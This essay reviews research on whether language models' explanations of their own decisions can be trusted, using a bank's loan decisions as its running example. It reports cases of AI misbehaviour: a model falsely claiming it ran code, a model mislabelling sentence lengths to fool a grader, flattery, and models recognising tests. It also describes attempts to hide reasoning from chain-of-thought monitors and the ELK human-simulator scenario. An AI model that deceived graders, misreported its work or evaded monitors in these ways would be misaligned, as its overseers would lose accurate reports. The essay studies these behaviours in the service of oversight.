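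This measure is attractive because researchers can calculate the similarity without checking or even understanding a report. But the scores varied widely within each group, and the groups overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues regard a high score as good evidence that a model reports accurately and a low score as weak evidence that it doesn't. An accurate model with a low score might be what they call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are correct but ungrounded.

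The measure may also partly reflect which copy a model started from, since every accurate model came from the later copy and every inaccurate one from the earlier copy. The researchers also compared 100 characters within the earlier copy, which avoids this problem. The correlation between similarity and accuracy there was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. That is far too weak for a bank to use to judge whether a particular explanation is right.

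The results only partly replicated on another family of models, Google's Gemma 4. Again, only the larger of the two models tested learned to report accurately, and it stored the preferences in early layers. But the accuracy of its reports did not lag behind the quality of its choices. In each training run, accuracy either rose with the quality of the choices or stayed low.

### Explanations that follow a model as it changes

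Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change the behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found this in models trained to predict their own tendency to agree with statements. The models' predictions improved, but the tendency shifted, so comparing the predictions with the training answers overstated how well the models knew themselves. The predictions needed to be compared with the trained models' behaviour, measured again after training.

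Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used this drift as a test. They gave Qwen3-8B exam questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and trained it to say how its answer would change if someone removed the hint. The correct explanations for training came from the original model's behaviour and stayed fixed throughout. A second term in the training objective discouraged the model from changing its answers:

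training loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

This reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the training explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model now answers B either way, the correct explanation is that removing the hint would change nothing. A model that had only learned to imitate its training explanations would still describe the original behaviour.

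On new questions where the original and current behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanations favoured its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements about Reddit posts and 63% for decisions about whether to refuse a request. The researchers call this tendency introspective coupling. They also checked whether the new behaviour had just become easier to explain. A fresh copy of Qwen, trained on explanations of the changed model, explained that model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the changed model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time.

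Without the term that discouraged drift, the result reversed: explanations matched the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues therefore suspected that the training explanations had to stay close enough to the model's current behaviour. To test this, they rewrote the explanations at every step so that a chosen percentage agreed with that behaviour. Coupling appeared when at least 70% agreed. At 60% or below, the model's explanations described both its current and original behaviour poorly.

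That threshold probably varies with the training setup. The experiment used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) five times higher than the main experiments, because at the usual rate even many wrong explanations did little damage. In another experiment, all the training explanations described a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, and agreed with Qwen's original behaviour on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still matched its own current behaviour better than they matched Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

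The researchers acknowledge that other results don't fit their account at all. Raising the learning rate made the model drift further from the training explanations, which should have weakened coupling, but coupling became stronger. When they trained only a small set of added weights, behaviour drifted but coupling did not appear.

Coupling also extended to behaviour the researchers added on purpose. While training the model to explain its answers to the exam questions, they also taught it arbitrary answers to nonsense science questions, without explanations. It then correctly explained its answers to these nonsense questions 90.5% of the time, and to ones it had never seen 79.8% of the time. When they added ordinary training material that changed how the model responded to hints or refused requests, its explanations changed accordingly.

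These are the best results so far for a bank that retrains its model and worries that the explanations will still describe the old one. They show that explanations can follow changes in behaviour without new examples, at least for the type of question used in training. But each model learned to explain the effect of only one kind of cue, and the question had to name that cue.

The model may also be answering by self-simulation, working out what it would say without the hint and reporting the result. Singh and colleagues discuss this possibility in connection with earlier work on self-prediction. Such an explanation would depend on the model's own workings, but it would predict the response to another input rather than record how the model reached this answer. Some evidence suggests that the answer and the explanation share a mechanism. When Guo and colleagues copied activations between prompts,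 the effects on the answer and the explanation correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.20 before training. The link was weaker and appeared in only one direction for the answer the model would have given without the hint, which self-simulation would have to produce.

### Rewarding explanations that help someone predict

A developer could also reward explanations for being useful instead of supplying the right ones. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applies this approach to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A second model reads the chain of thought and predicts how the first will answer a changed version of the question. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state explicitly what influenced its answer, and training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely.

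In one set of experiments, the changed question was the same question without a planted hint. A good chain of thought then has to credit the hint when, and only when, it changed the answer. On a dataset of logical inferences, the share of hint-driven answers that the second model caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate, which ordinary disclosure rates leave out, shows that the trained model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had not just learned to credit the hint every time.

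In one question, a woman had eaten the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and the user suggested that this was no big deal. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion and agreed with it, but did not say that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer as before. It was no less inclined to flatter the user, but a reader could now see this from its explanation.

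Training helped much less with hints against an option, such as a comment in the prompt marking one answer as incorrect. Hase and Potts scored the results with a measure that is high only if the second model both catches hint-driven answers and avoids false alarms:

score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

For Qwen3-235B, this rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. An auditor who tested only hints in favour of an option would overrate the model.

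The gains were even smaller without a planted hint. When another model had turned the original into a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least", training improved predictions by only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four datasets in the main experiment, this gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning text. The researchers also did not see training on one kind of changed question help with the other. The models seem to have learned mostly how to disclose hints, which is a much narrower skill than explaining an answer.

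### Training on behaviour that occurs naturally

More varied training data might produce a more general skill. *Would this change your answer?* used thousands of behaviours that CHIVE had found in ordinary conversations and investigated by editing the prompts. After each of its own responses, the model had to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B this way, on roughly 40,000 examples each.

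They then tested the models on planted hints, which were not part of the training. The table gives the rate at which each model said that removing the hint would change its answer when it would, minus the rate at which it said so when it would not. As with explainers A and B, 0 means that the reports are unrelated to the cause.

| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same text |
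|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B, hints in exam questions | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hints in exam questions | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Before training, the smaller model almost always said yes and the larger one almost never did. Training improved both, though the larger model still said yes so rarely that the table understates how well its probabilities separated the two kinds of case. Both models also improved on new behaviours from a different source of conversations, where they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the task and no access to their internals.

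That last comparison suggests that the models may have learned to judge the text rather than to introspect. A cross-model control supports this. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen, and Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. Swapping their roles gave the same result. An earlier experiment with the same two models did find an advantage for self-explanation on planted hints, and the researchers are unsure why theirs did not. Perhaps a model first has to learn its general habits, which any model can learn from the data, and needs more training before it benefits from information that only it has.

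Training on open-ended explanations, in which the model had to say what caused its behaviour, worked less well. On planted hints, the larger model's accuracy at saying whether the hint had mattered rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller model did not improve. On ordinary behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak models predict what would happen after an edit but misled strong ones, because they made specific, confident claims that were often wrong. The models learned to produce explanations that looked well investigated faster than they learned to identify the cause. Users such as a bank's staff could easily trust these explanations more than the vague ones they replaced.

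*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from adding a separate role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer runs on the same network as the assistant that users talk to. Other researchers have trained models to admit misconduct, but the observer's training rewards only accuracy, on any question about the assistant's behaviour. In one conversation, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer reported that no code had run.

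The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of problem that its training had not covered, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. Its average area under the curve was 0.907 (guessing would give 0.5). Asking the assistant directly gave 0.776, and asking a more capable outside model to read the conversation gave 0.828. Training the observer also raised the score for asking the assistant directly to 0.892, so the assistant had become either more candid or better informed about itself.

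Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that sharing a network with the assistant helps. That conclusion conflicts with the result from CHIVE. However, both models did worse than the outside model, which scored 0.828 without this training, so they may have been poor at the task. Giving the outside model the same training would be a stronger control.

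The researchers leave open whether the observer introspects or has learned a good model of how the assistant behaves. All of the observer's scores come from yes-or-no judgements, and the researchers did not measure the accuracy of its free-form answers. A bank could ask such an observer whether an applicant's postcode had affected a decision, but someone would have to suspect this first.

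## From correct explanations in tests to reliability in untested cases

Nearly all the results so far, including the observer's scores, come from cases where researchers already knew the right answer because they had planted a hint, edited a prompt or measured a preference. A bank that wants to rely on explanations of decisions nobody has investigated has to infer how good those explanations are from the ones somebody has checked.

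### The case for relying on a track record

People make this kind of inference all the time. A parent who reads 39 °C on a thermometer and concludes that a child has a fever usually can't explain how the thermometer works, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the thermometer comparison to David Armstrong, who in 1973 likened a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature.

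In 1979 Alvin Goldman developed a similar idea into a theory called process reliabilism. On this theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning qualify, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, but it has to be well above half and can be below 100%. The believer doesn't need to understand the process.

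When a loan officer accepts a model's explanation, part of the process that forms the officer's belief happens inside the model. Sanford Goldberg has argued that a belief based on someone else's word is justified only if the speaker formed it reliably enough. If the same holds for models, an officer could be justified in believing a reliable model's explanations even though nobody can describe how the model produces them.

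In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a view of this kind for computer simulations. They call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and check every step of its justification. Most scientific simulations are opaque to everyone because they have too many steps. If trust required checking them all, scientists would have to stop believing their simulations. They argue that scientists are justified in believing the results when the simulation is a reliable process, a position they call computational reliabilism. In a later chapter, Durán extends it to algorithms more generally, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies it to medical AI.

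The best argument for trusting self-explanations on their record is similar. Nobody can check the billions of operations behind an explanation, but people also rely on weather forecasts without checking the calculations behind them. If a model's explanations have been right in thousands of varied cases, a bank seems to have the same grounds for believing the next one as the parent has for believing the thermometer. The record may even be better evidence than inspecting the model, since the inspection tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help anyone predict what a model would do.

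But the evidence that thermometers and simulations are reliable goes beyond their track records. Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability for simulations: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. The sources other than the history help scientists judge where a simulation stops being accurate. Scientists can use physics to make the same judgment about thermometers. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer that has been right ten thousand times between 0 °C and 40 °C will still be useless on an Antarctic winter night. No one could learn this from the ten thousand readings alone. Nobody yet has a comparable theory of where a language model's explanations stop being accurate.

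Even if the explanations are reliable, the bank also needs evidence that they are. Laurence BonJour made a similar point against reliabilism with the example of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think he has it. His clairvoyance gives him a true belief that the President is in New York, but most people would say he isn't justified in holding it. Some reliabilists disagree, but a regulator would probably agree with BonJour.

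### Which cases a record covers

A record always belongs to some class of cases, and Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that reliabilists have no principled way to choose the class. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. The events in Smith's eyes and brain happen only once. Only a type of process can have an error rate, and these events belong to countless types. Beliefs that come from vision are fairly reliable, and those that come from seeing distinctive maple leaves are much more so. Beliefs about the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction are generally unreliable, and Smith's belief is one of these too, because the window is a solid obstruction that happens to be transparent. Conee and Feldman call reliabilism "radically incomplete"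 until someone specifies the relevant type, and they consider the prospects of doing so worse than bleak.

Explanations raise the same problem. Explainer B, from the earlier loan example, is right in 80% of all cases, but in 94% of the cases where it names income. For an applicant who is given income as the reason, 94% seems the better figure. Explainer A is also right in 80% of all cases, with 100% accuracy when income decided the case and 0% when postcode did. The officer can't use this breakdown without already knowing what decided the case.

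In practice, then, the bank should define its classes by things it can observe before it knows whether an explanation is right, such as the stated reason, the type of loan or the version of the model. This still leaves a choice of classes, and a rule that James Beebe has proposed for beliefs would help. Among the beliefs that a given mental procedure produces, the rule picks the broadest class that contains the belief in question and that nobody can divide further in a statistically relevant way. The bank would keep dividing its cases as long as the divisions changed the error rate. Critics reply that the rule may not pick out a single class, or may end with one class of true beliefs and another of false ones. The bank avoids the second problem if it allows only divisions it can make in advance, but each division leaves fewer tests per class.

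Goldman thinks that people can often judge reliability without an exact class. In his example, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots and concludes that her way of shooting is reliable, though he couldn't describe it in detail. His conclusion seems right for her next shot in the same gym. But her record gives him less reason to expect her to score outdoors in a strong wind, and he can't judge how much less without some idea of how she shoots. The usefulness of models' explanations also depends on the setting, since they helped predictors far more on diabetes records than on moral dilemmas.

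Juan Comesaña replies to Conee and Feldman that rival theories of justification face the generality problem too. People who would rather inspect a model than rely on its record also face it. Researchers who show that 50 explanations depended on the causes named in them still have only 50 cases, and they too have to decide which other cases are similar enough for the result to apply.

### How many correct explanations it takes

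Once the bank has chosen a class and can draw cases from it at random, it can calculate how much a record supports. Suppose that a fraction p of the explanations in the class are wrong. If the tests are independent, the chance that n explanations are all correct is:

chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of tests would come out clean. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n:

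95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

Finding no errors in 299 explanations supports an error rate under 1%, and finding none in about 3,000 supports a rate under 0.1%. If there are a few errors, considerably more explanations must be tested to support the same rates.

| Error rate the bank wants to stay under | Tests needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
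| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

Current models would probably not produce such clean records, because roughly 5% to 15% of explanations misled every predictor in the experiment by Mayne, Kang and colleagues. If the bank's model gave wrong explanations 5% of the time, its chance of passing all 299 tests would be about two in ten million.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the bank takes 30 applications, rewords each in ten ways and gets 300 correct explanations. If rewording never changes the model's explanation, the bank has effectively run only 30 tests, which support only the claim that the error rate is under about 10%. This worry is realistic because the failures that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found in Llama 3.3 70B mostly persisted through 50 rewordings.

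Even a random sample can miss a whole class of failures. Suppose that explanations are always wrong in the 2% of cases where postcode decided the outcome, and always right elsewhere. The chance that 100 random tests include none of those cases is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. With 299 tests it falls to 0.2%, but a class that made up 0.1% of cases would still have a 74% chance of being missed. The bank's conclusion that fewer than 1% of its explanations are wrong would be true even though every applicant in that class got a false explanation.

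If the bank suspects that such a class exists, it can examine those cases separately, but a random sample won't contain many of them. If the class makes up 2% of cases, about six of 299 tests would come from it, and six correct explanations support only the claim that the error rate in the class is under 39%. The bank would have to draw about 15,000 cases at random to get 299 from the class. It could select them directly if it could recognise them, but it wanted the explanations so that it could recognise postcode decisions.

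In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed how quickly testing becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. For example, they considered the requirement that flight-control software fail less than once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. They also calculated that if someone with no prior opinion about a program sees it run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about 50%.

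A similar calculation works for explanations. If the bank starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, then after n correct explanations:

chance that the next m are all correct = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 correct explanations, the chance that the next 3,000 will all be correct is about 50%. If the bank sends 100,000 rejection letters a year, the chance of a year without a wrong explanation is about 3%.

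Someone who was more confident at the start would be more confident at the end, but the extra confidence would not have come from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini thought other sources of confidence, such as experience with similar products, good development practices and formal proofs, could help but could not justify targets as extreme as one failure in a billion hours. A bank may not need anything so strict, since it could tolerate one wrong letter in a thousand. The limit matters more if a single wrong explanation could do great harm.

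### When the scoring is uncertain

So far the calculations have assumed that testers can tell right explanations from wrong ones without error. If a person or another model scores the explanations, the recorded error rate also depends on the scorer:

recorded error rate = (share of wrong explanations the scorer catches × true error rate) + (share of right explanations the scorer rejects × (1 − true error rate))

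If 1% of explanations are wrong, and the scorer catches 70% of the wrong ones and rejects 2% of the right ones, the recorded error rate will be about 2.7%. About three-quarters of the recorded errors will be correct explanations that the scorer rejected.

If the bank knew exactly how often the scorer makes each kind of mistake, it could calculate the true error rate from the recorded one. But if it knows only that the scorer rejects between 1% and 3% of correct explanations, the recorded 2.7% is compatible with any true error rate from zero to about 2.4%. More tests would determine the recorded rate more precisely but would not narrow this range.

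A scorer that misses errors can also make a record look better than it is. If it catches only half of the wrong explanations, 299 passes support an error rate under 2%, not 1%. The problem is worse if it misses the plausible errors. A scorer who expects low income to be the reason may pass every wrong explanation that cites it, and then none of those errors would appear in the record. In practice, scoring methods can give widely different results, as Young's two counts of disclosure did.

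Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem bootstrapping. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and so that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. One proposed diagnosis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that her investigation could never have produced evidence against the gauge. A bank would come close to repeating Roxanne's mistake if it had a model's explanations scored by the model itself, or by a second model with the same assumptions about why applicants get rejected.

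To find out how often a scorer is wrong, the bank needs cases in which it knows the true basis from another source. By the same arithmetic, the scorer would have to catch all of 299 wrong explanations to support the claim that it misses fewer than 1% of such explanations.

### Cases in which nobody can establish the true basis

All these figures apply only to cases that the testers could have sampled. If nobody can establish the true basis of some decisions, those decisions can't be in the sample, however large it is. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why good results elsewhere may provide no evidence about such cases.

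"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each of many possible sequences of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in these cases, the AI must in some sense have worked out what happened to the diamond. Its developers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses the AI's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

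The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both get perfect scores in training. The direct translator translates what the AI has worked out into human terms. The human simulator answers with what it predicts a person would conclude from the video and the actions. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. When the diamond is gone but the video would fool people into thinking it is there, the human simulator answers that it is there, while the direct translator answers that it is gone.

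Bayes' rule shows why more tests of this kind don't help:

odds after the tests = odds before the tests × (chance of the results with a translator ÷ chance of the results with a simulator)

Here the odds are those of having a translator rather than a simulator. Both reporters give the same answers in cases that people can check, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many tests the developers run. If people mislabel some cases, the results favour the simulator, because it makes the same mistakes. The simulator lacks the sensitivity that Nozick required for knowledge, but this shows only in cases that nobody can score.

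Christiano and colleagues restrict their argument to plain facts about the outside world, such as where the diamond is, and leave aside questions about the AI's aims. A model's explanation of its own decision is a different kind of report, so the argument applies only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. An explainer that gives whatever reason a well-informed reader would find most likely resembles the human simulator. It would correctly explain every decision whose reason such a reader could work out. But if the bank's model rejected someone because of a pattern in the application that no reader would have suspected, this explainer would cite the debt ratio instead.

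### Replies and what they assume

One reply is that training will tend to produce the direct translator anyway, because reading off what the AI has already worked out may be easier than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, but it assumes that translation is easier for training to find. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, explanations followed the model's current behaviour in one setup and its original behaviour in another, which suggests that training can produce either kind of explanation.

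Testers could also use cases they know more about than an ordinary observer does. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault and tries to fool other people. The camera's software might have a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits the ninth, while an observer checks the 12th, 17th and 90th and finds nothing wrong. If the operator labels the case, a reporter that imitates the observer gets it wrong.

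Planted cues work in much the same way, because the experimenter knows about a cause that a reader might overlook. They can expose an explainer that gives only the obvious reason, which is progress. But a reporter that checked for all hundred weaknesses would pass the operator's test and still miss one that no person could have thought of. The reply assumes that somebody could plant every cause that matters. The cross-model control by Karvonen and colleagues gives evidence for this worry, because an outside model did as well on such tests as the model itself.

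A more ambitious reply is to use AI assistants to improve human understanding until people can judge the difficult cases. This assumes that the assistants are honest and that scientific understanding can keep up with what a network learns in training. Christiano and colleagues doubt the second assumption. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The developers would then lack the resources to gain the understanding they needed.

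They also consider a speculative method called imitative generalisation, which searches for the changes to people's picture of the world that would make their predictions most accurate. People would then use the improved picture to label the difficult cases. The method assumes that the improved picture still contains familiar concepts. But the picture that predicts best might not include the concept of a diamond, in which case nobody would know how to use it to answer the question.

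Developers could instead choose between reporters by something other than the answers themselves. For example, they might reward a reporter whose answers are sensitive to the AI's internal state, since the human simulator described above uses only the video and the actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the answers that a person would consider possible. Its answers would change with the state but would not describe it. This possibility is also a reason for caution about grounding, and the self-ratings that Martorell and Bianchi studied had a similar weakness.

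These counterexamples show only that something could go wrong. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case and reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it would fail. They also assume that both the AI and the person reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. They concede that real models will be messier, but argue that a good method should work in the simple case too, and that messiness is unlikely to make honest reporting easier.

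A model with a perfect record on checkable cases could therefore still have a human simulator, but the argument doesn't establish how likely this is for any given model. Evidence about how the developers trained the model, or about how it produces its explanations internally, could change how likely this seems before any testing. People can also make more cases checkable, as Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues did when they compared loan applications that differed in a single sentence.

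### Recognised tests and new versions of a model

Even when testers can establish the true basis, the model may treat a test differently from ordinary use. In a UK AI Security Institute test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). A model can consider this without changing its explanations, so the figure doesn't show that test results are misleading, but it does affect what a bank can infer from them. If the model considered it as often in the bank's own tests, only about 12 of 300 would show how it explains itself when it isn't considering whether it is being tested. Twelve correct explanations support an error rate under 22%, while 300 would support one under 1%. The bank can use the larger number only if it has reason to think that considering the possibility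 of a test doesn't affect the model's explanations.

A record can also go out of date. The philosopher Matthew Frise has raised this as a problem for reliabilism, because the same process can be more reliable at one time than at another. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so someone who judges today's forecast by the whole record will trust it too little. A language model's reliability can rise or fall abruptly, since a developer may replace one version with another overnight.

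OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's tests, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But its monitorability decreased, so customers could not have inferred from its better behaviour that its reasoning was as informative as Sol's. The decrease shows that a property closely related to accuracy can get worse while others improve, though it doesn't show how many more of Astra's explanations are false.

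The change may be part of a trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how several stages of development affect two indirect measures of monitorability. They acknowledge that both measures are imperfect, but conclude that as developers scale models up, the models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. If they are right, a bank should expect a record based on chains of thought to overstate how informative later models' chains of thought will be.

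An old record is still some evidence about the new model if the two versions are similar. The bank might count each test of the old version as a tenth of a test of the new one, so that 3,000 correct explanations would count as 300. But the right fraction depends on how similar the two models are, which the bank can't judge from the old record alone. It would have to rerun at least some of the tests on the new model.

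## Using explanations that are correct only some of the time

A bank that has to repeat its tests whenever the developer replaces the model may never have an up-to-date error rate for the model's explanations, but it still has to decide what to do with explanations that are right only some of the time. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if an explanation method is right 90% of the time, nobody can trust its explanations, or the model behind them, because a tenth of the explanations are wrong.

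Rudin was writing about separate, simpler models that imitate a complicated one, but the argument applies just as well to self-explanations. One example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organisation, built a simple model to imitate COMPAS's scores. That model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that the scores may depend on race only indirectly, through its correlations with age and criminal history. An explanation can therefore match a model's predictions closely and still be wrong about their cause.

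Rudin would rather people use models simple enough to understand directly. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Much of a loan application is numbers on a form, so the bank could probably take this advice. The advice is less helpful to someone who needs a model to read letters or write code.

### What the argument assumes

Rudin's conclusion follows only if users can't tell which tenth of the explanations is wrong and must rely on each one unchecked. Suppose a bank has 1,000 explanations, 100 of them wrong. If 80 of the errors are among the 200 explanations that the model gave with low confidence, the other 800 contain only 20 errors, a rate of 2.5%. Some models may already allow a cruder version of this sorting, since Claude Opus 4.5's explanations helped predictors much more when it reported high confidence.

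Checking can have a similar effect even when right and wrong explanations look the same. Suppose the bank tests all 1,000 explanations, and its test catches 80% of the 100 wrong ones but also rejects 5% of the 900 right ones. The bank keeps 875 explanations, of which 20 are wrong (2.3%). This leaves 125 decisions without a usable explanation, including 45 whose explanations were right.

Rudin's step from distrusting the explanations to distrusting the model assumes that the explanations are the only evidence about the model. A bank can also see whether the borrowers it approved repay their loans. But repayment records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, or whether religion influenced any decisions. If the bank needs to trust its model on those points, the step is more reasonable.

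### Admissions and silence

Even before checking anything, a user can learn more from some explanations than from others. Suppose a planted cue determines 30% of a model's answers. The model admits this in 25% of those cases, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, and wrongly credits the cue in 1% of the other cases. In 1,000 answers, the numbers are:

| | Cue determined the answer | Cue did not | Total |
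|---|---|---|---|
| Model credits the cue | 75 | 7 | 82 |
| Model is silent about the cue | 225 | 693 | 918 |

An admission raises the probability that the cue determined the answer from 30% to about 91% (75 of 82 cases), while silence lowers it only to about 25% (225 of 918). An admission is therefore good evidence that the cue mattered, but silence is almost no evidence that it didn't. For silence to lower the probability to 1%, the model would have to admit the cue's influence in about 98% of the cases where the cue determined the answer.

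The value of an admission depends heavily on the false-claim rate, which the example above assumed to be 1%. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how often three models confessed to traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5% of the questions about each of four traits, but Llama 3.3 70B did so on 17.5% to 20%. In the example, an admission would raise the probability to 81% if the false-claim rate were 2.5%, but only to 35% if it were 20%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been true, though, since a model can invent citations without being trained to.

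The rate at which models admit failure may not be stable either. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle and rewarded only correct solutions. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In another experiment, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding. Across six versions, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%.

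Admitting a failure is different from naming a cause. But if admissions about cues varied as much as admissions did in the first experiment, then when a model didn't mention a cue, there would be a 24% chance that the cue had mattered in one trained copy and a 4% chance in another. Feng and colleagues made admissions more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed puzzles, but the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

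### Reasoning that reveals a cause without admitting it

A chain of thought can show what influenced an answer even if the model never acknowledges the influence. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) proposes treating the chain as a scratchpad that the model needs for hard problems, and asking what a reader can work out from it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave two Claude models and a Qwen model maths problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers that the models were very unlikely to guess, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

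The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to ones the model had to work out. For one clue, the model had to solve a brainteaser in an email and add four to the result. METR examined 21,272 responses to clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning. It found only three in which a model might have neither shown the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

The models often failed to mention easy clues, but another model could usually detect that they had used one. OpenAI's o3 read each problem and response without seeing the clue. It caught 99.3% of the responses that relied on a clue and raised false alarms on 3.8% of those that didn't. In the example with the planted cue, an alarm from a detector this accurate would raise the probability that the model used the cue from 30% to 92%, making it about as informative as an admission. No alarm would lower the probability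 to 0.3%, compared with 25% when the model doesn't mention the cue.

Those rates probably overstate how well the method works. The problems with clues were too hard for the models, but they could sometimes solve the ones without clues. The detector may therefore have partly recognised when a model struggled and then suddenly had an answer. METR acknowledges this difference, and also that it told the models to use the clues. Expert prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide what they were doing, but couldn't get past the detector, largely because the resulting reasoning looked so strange. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra may be harder to monitor.

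METR expects the method to work much less well for simple influences, which is a more serious problem for the bank. One of METR's examples is a model that takes a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV. A model doesn't need several written steps to treat applicants differently because of their religion, so its chain of thought may contain no trace of this.

### Training models to confess

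Developers can also try to make admissions more common. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed and assesses whether it did. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and what the confession says doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another by admitting what it did.

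OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way. In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, which could fool the grader. It then confessed that it hadn't kept to the required lengths.

Across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The model would have left about 9% of its misbehaviour unconfessed if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. The 4.4% therefore can't replace the 75% rate of silence in the earlier example.

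Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession, because a model that has cheated can point to how it cheated and the grader can easily confirm this. In one experiment, they used a weak grader to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate.

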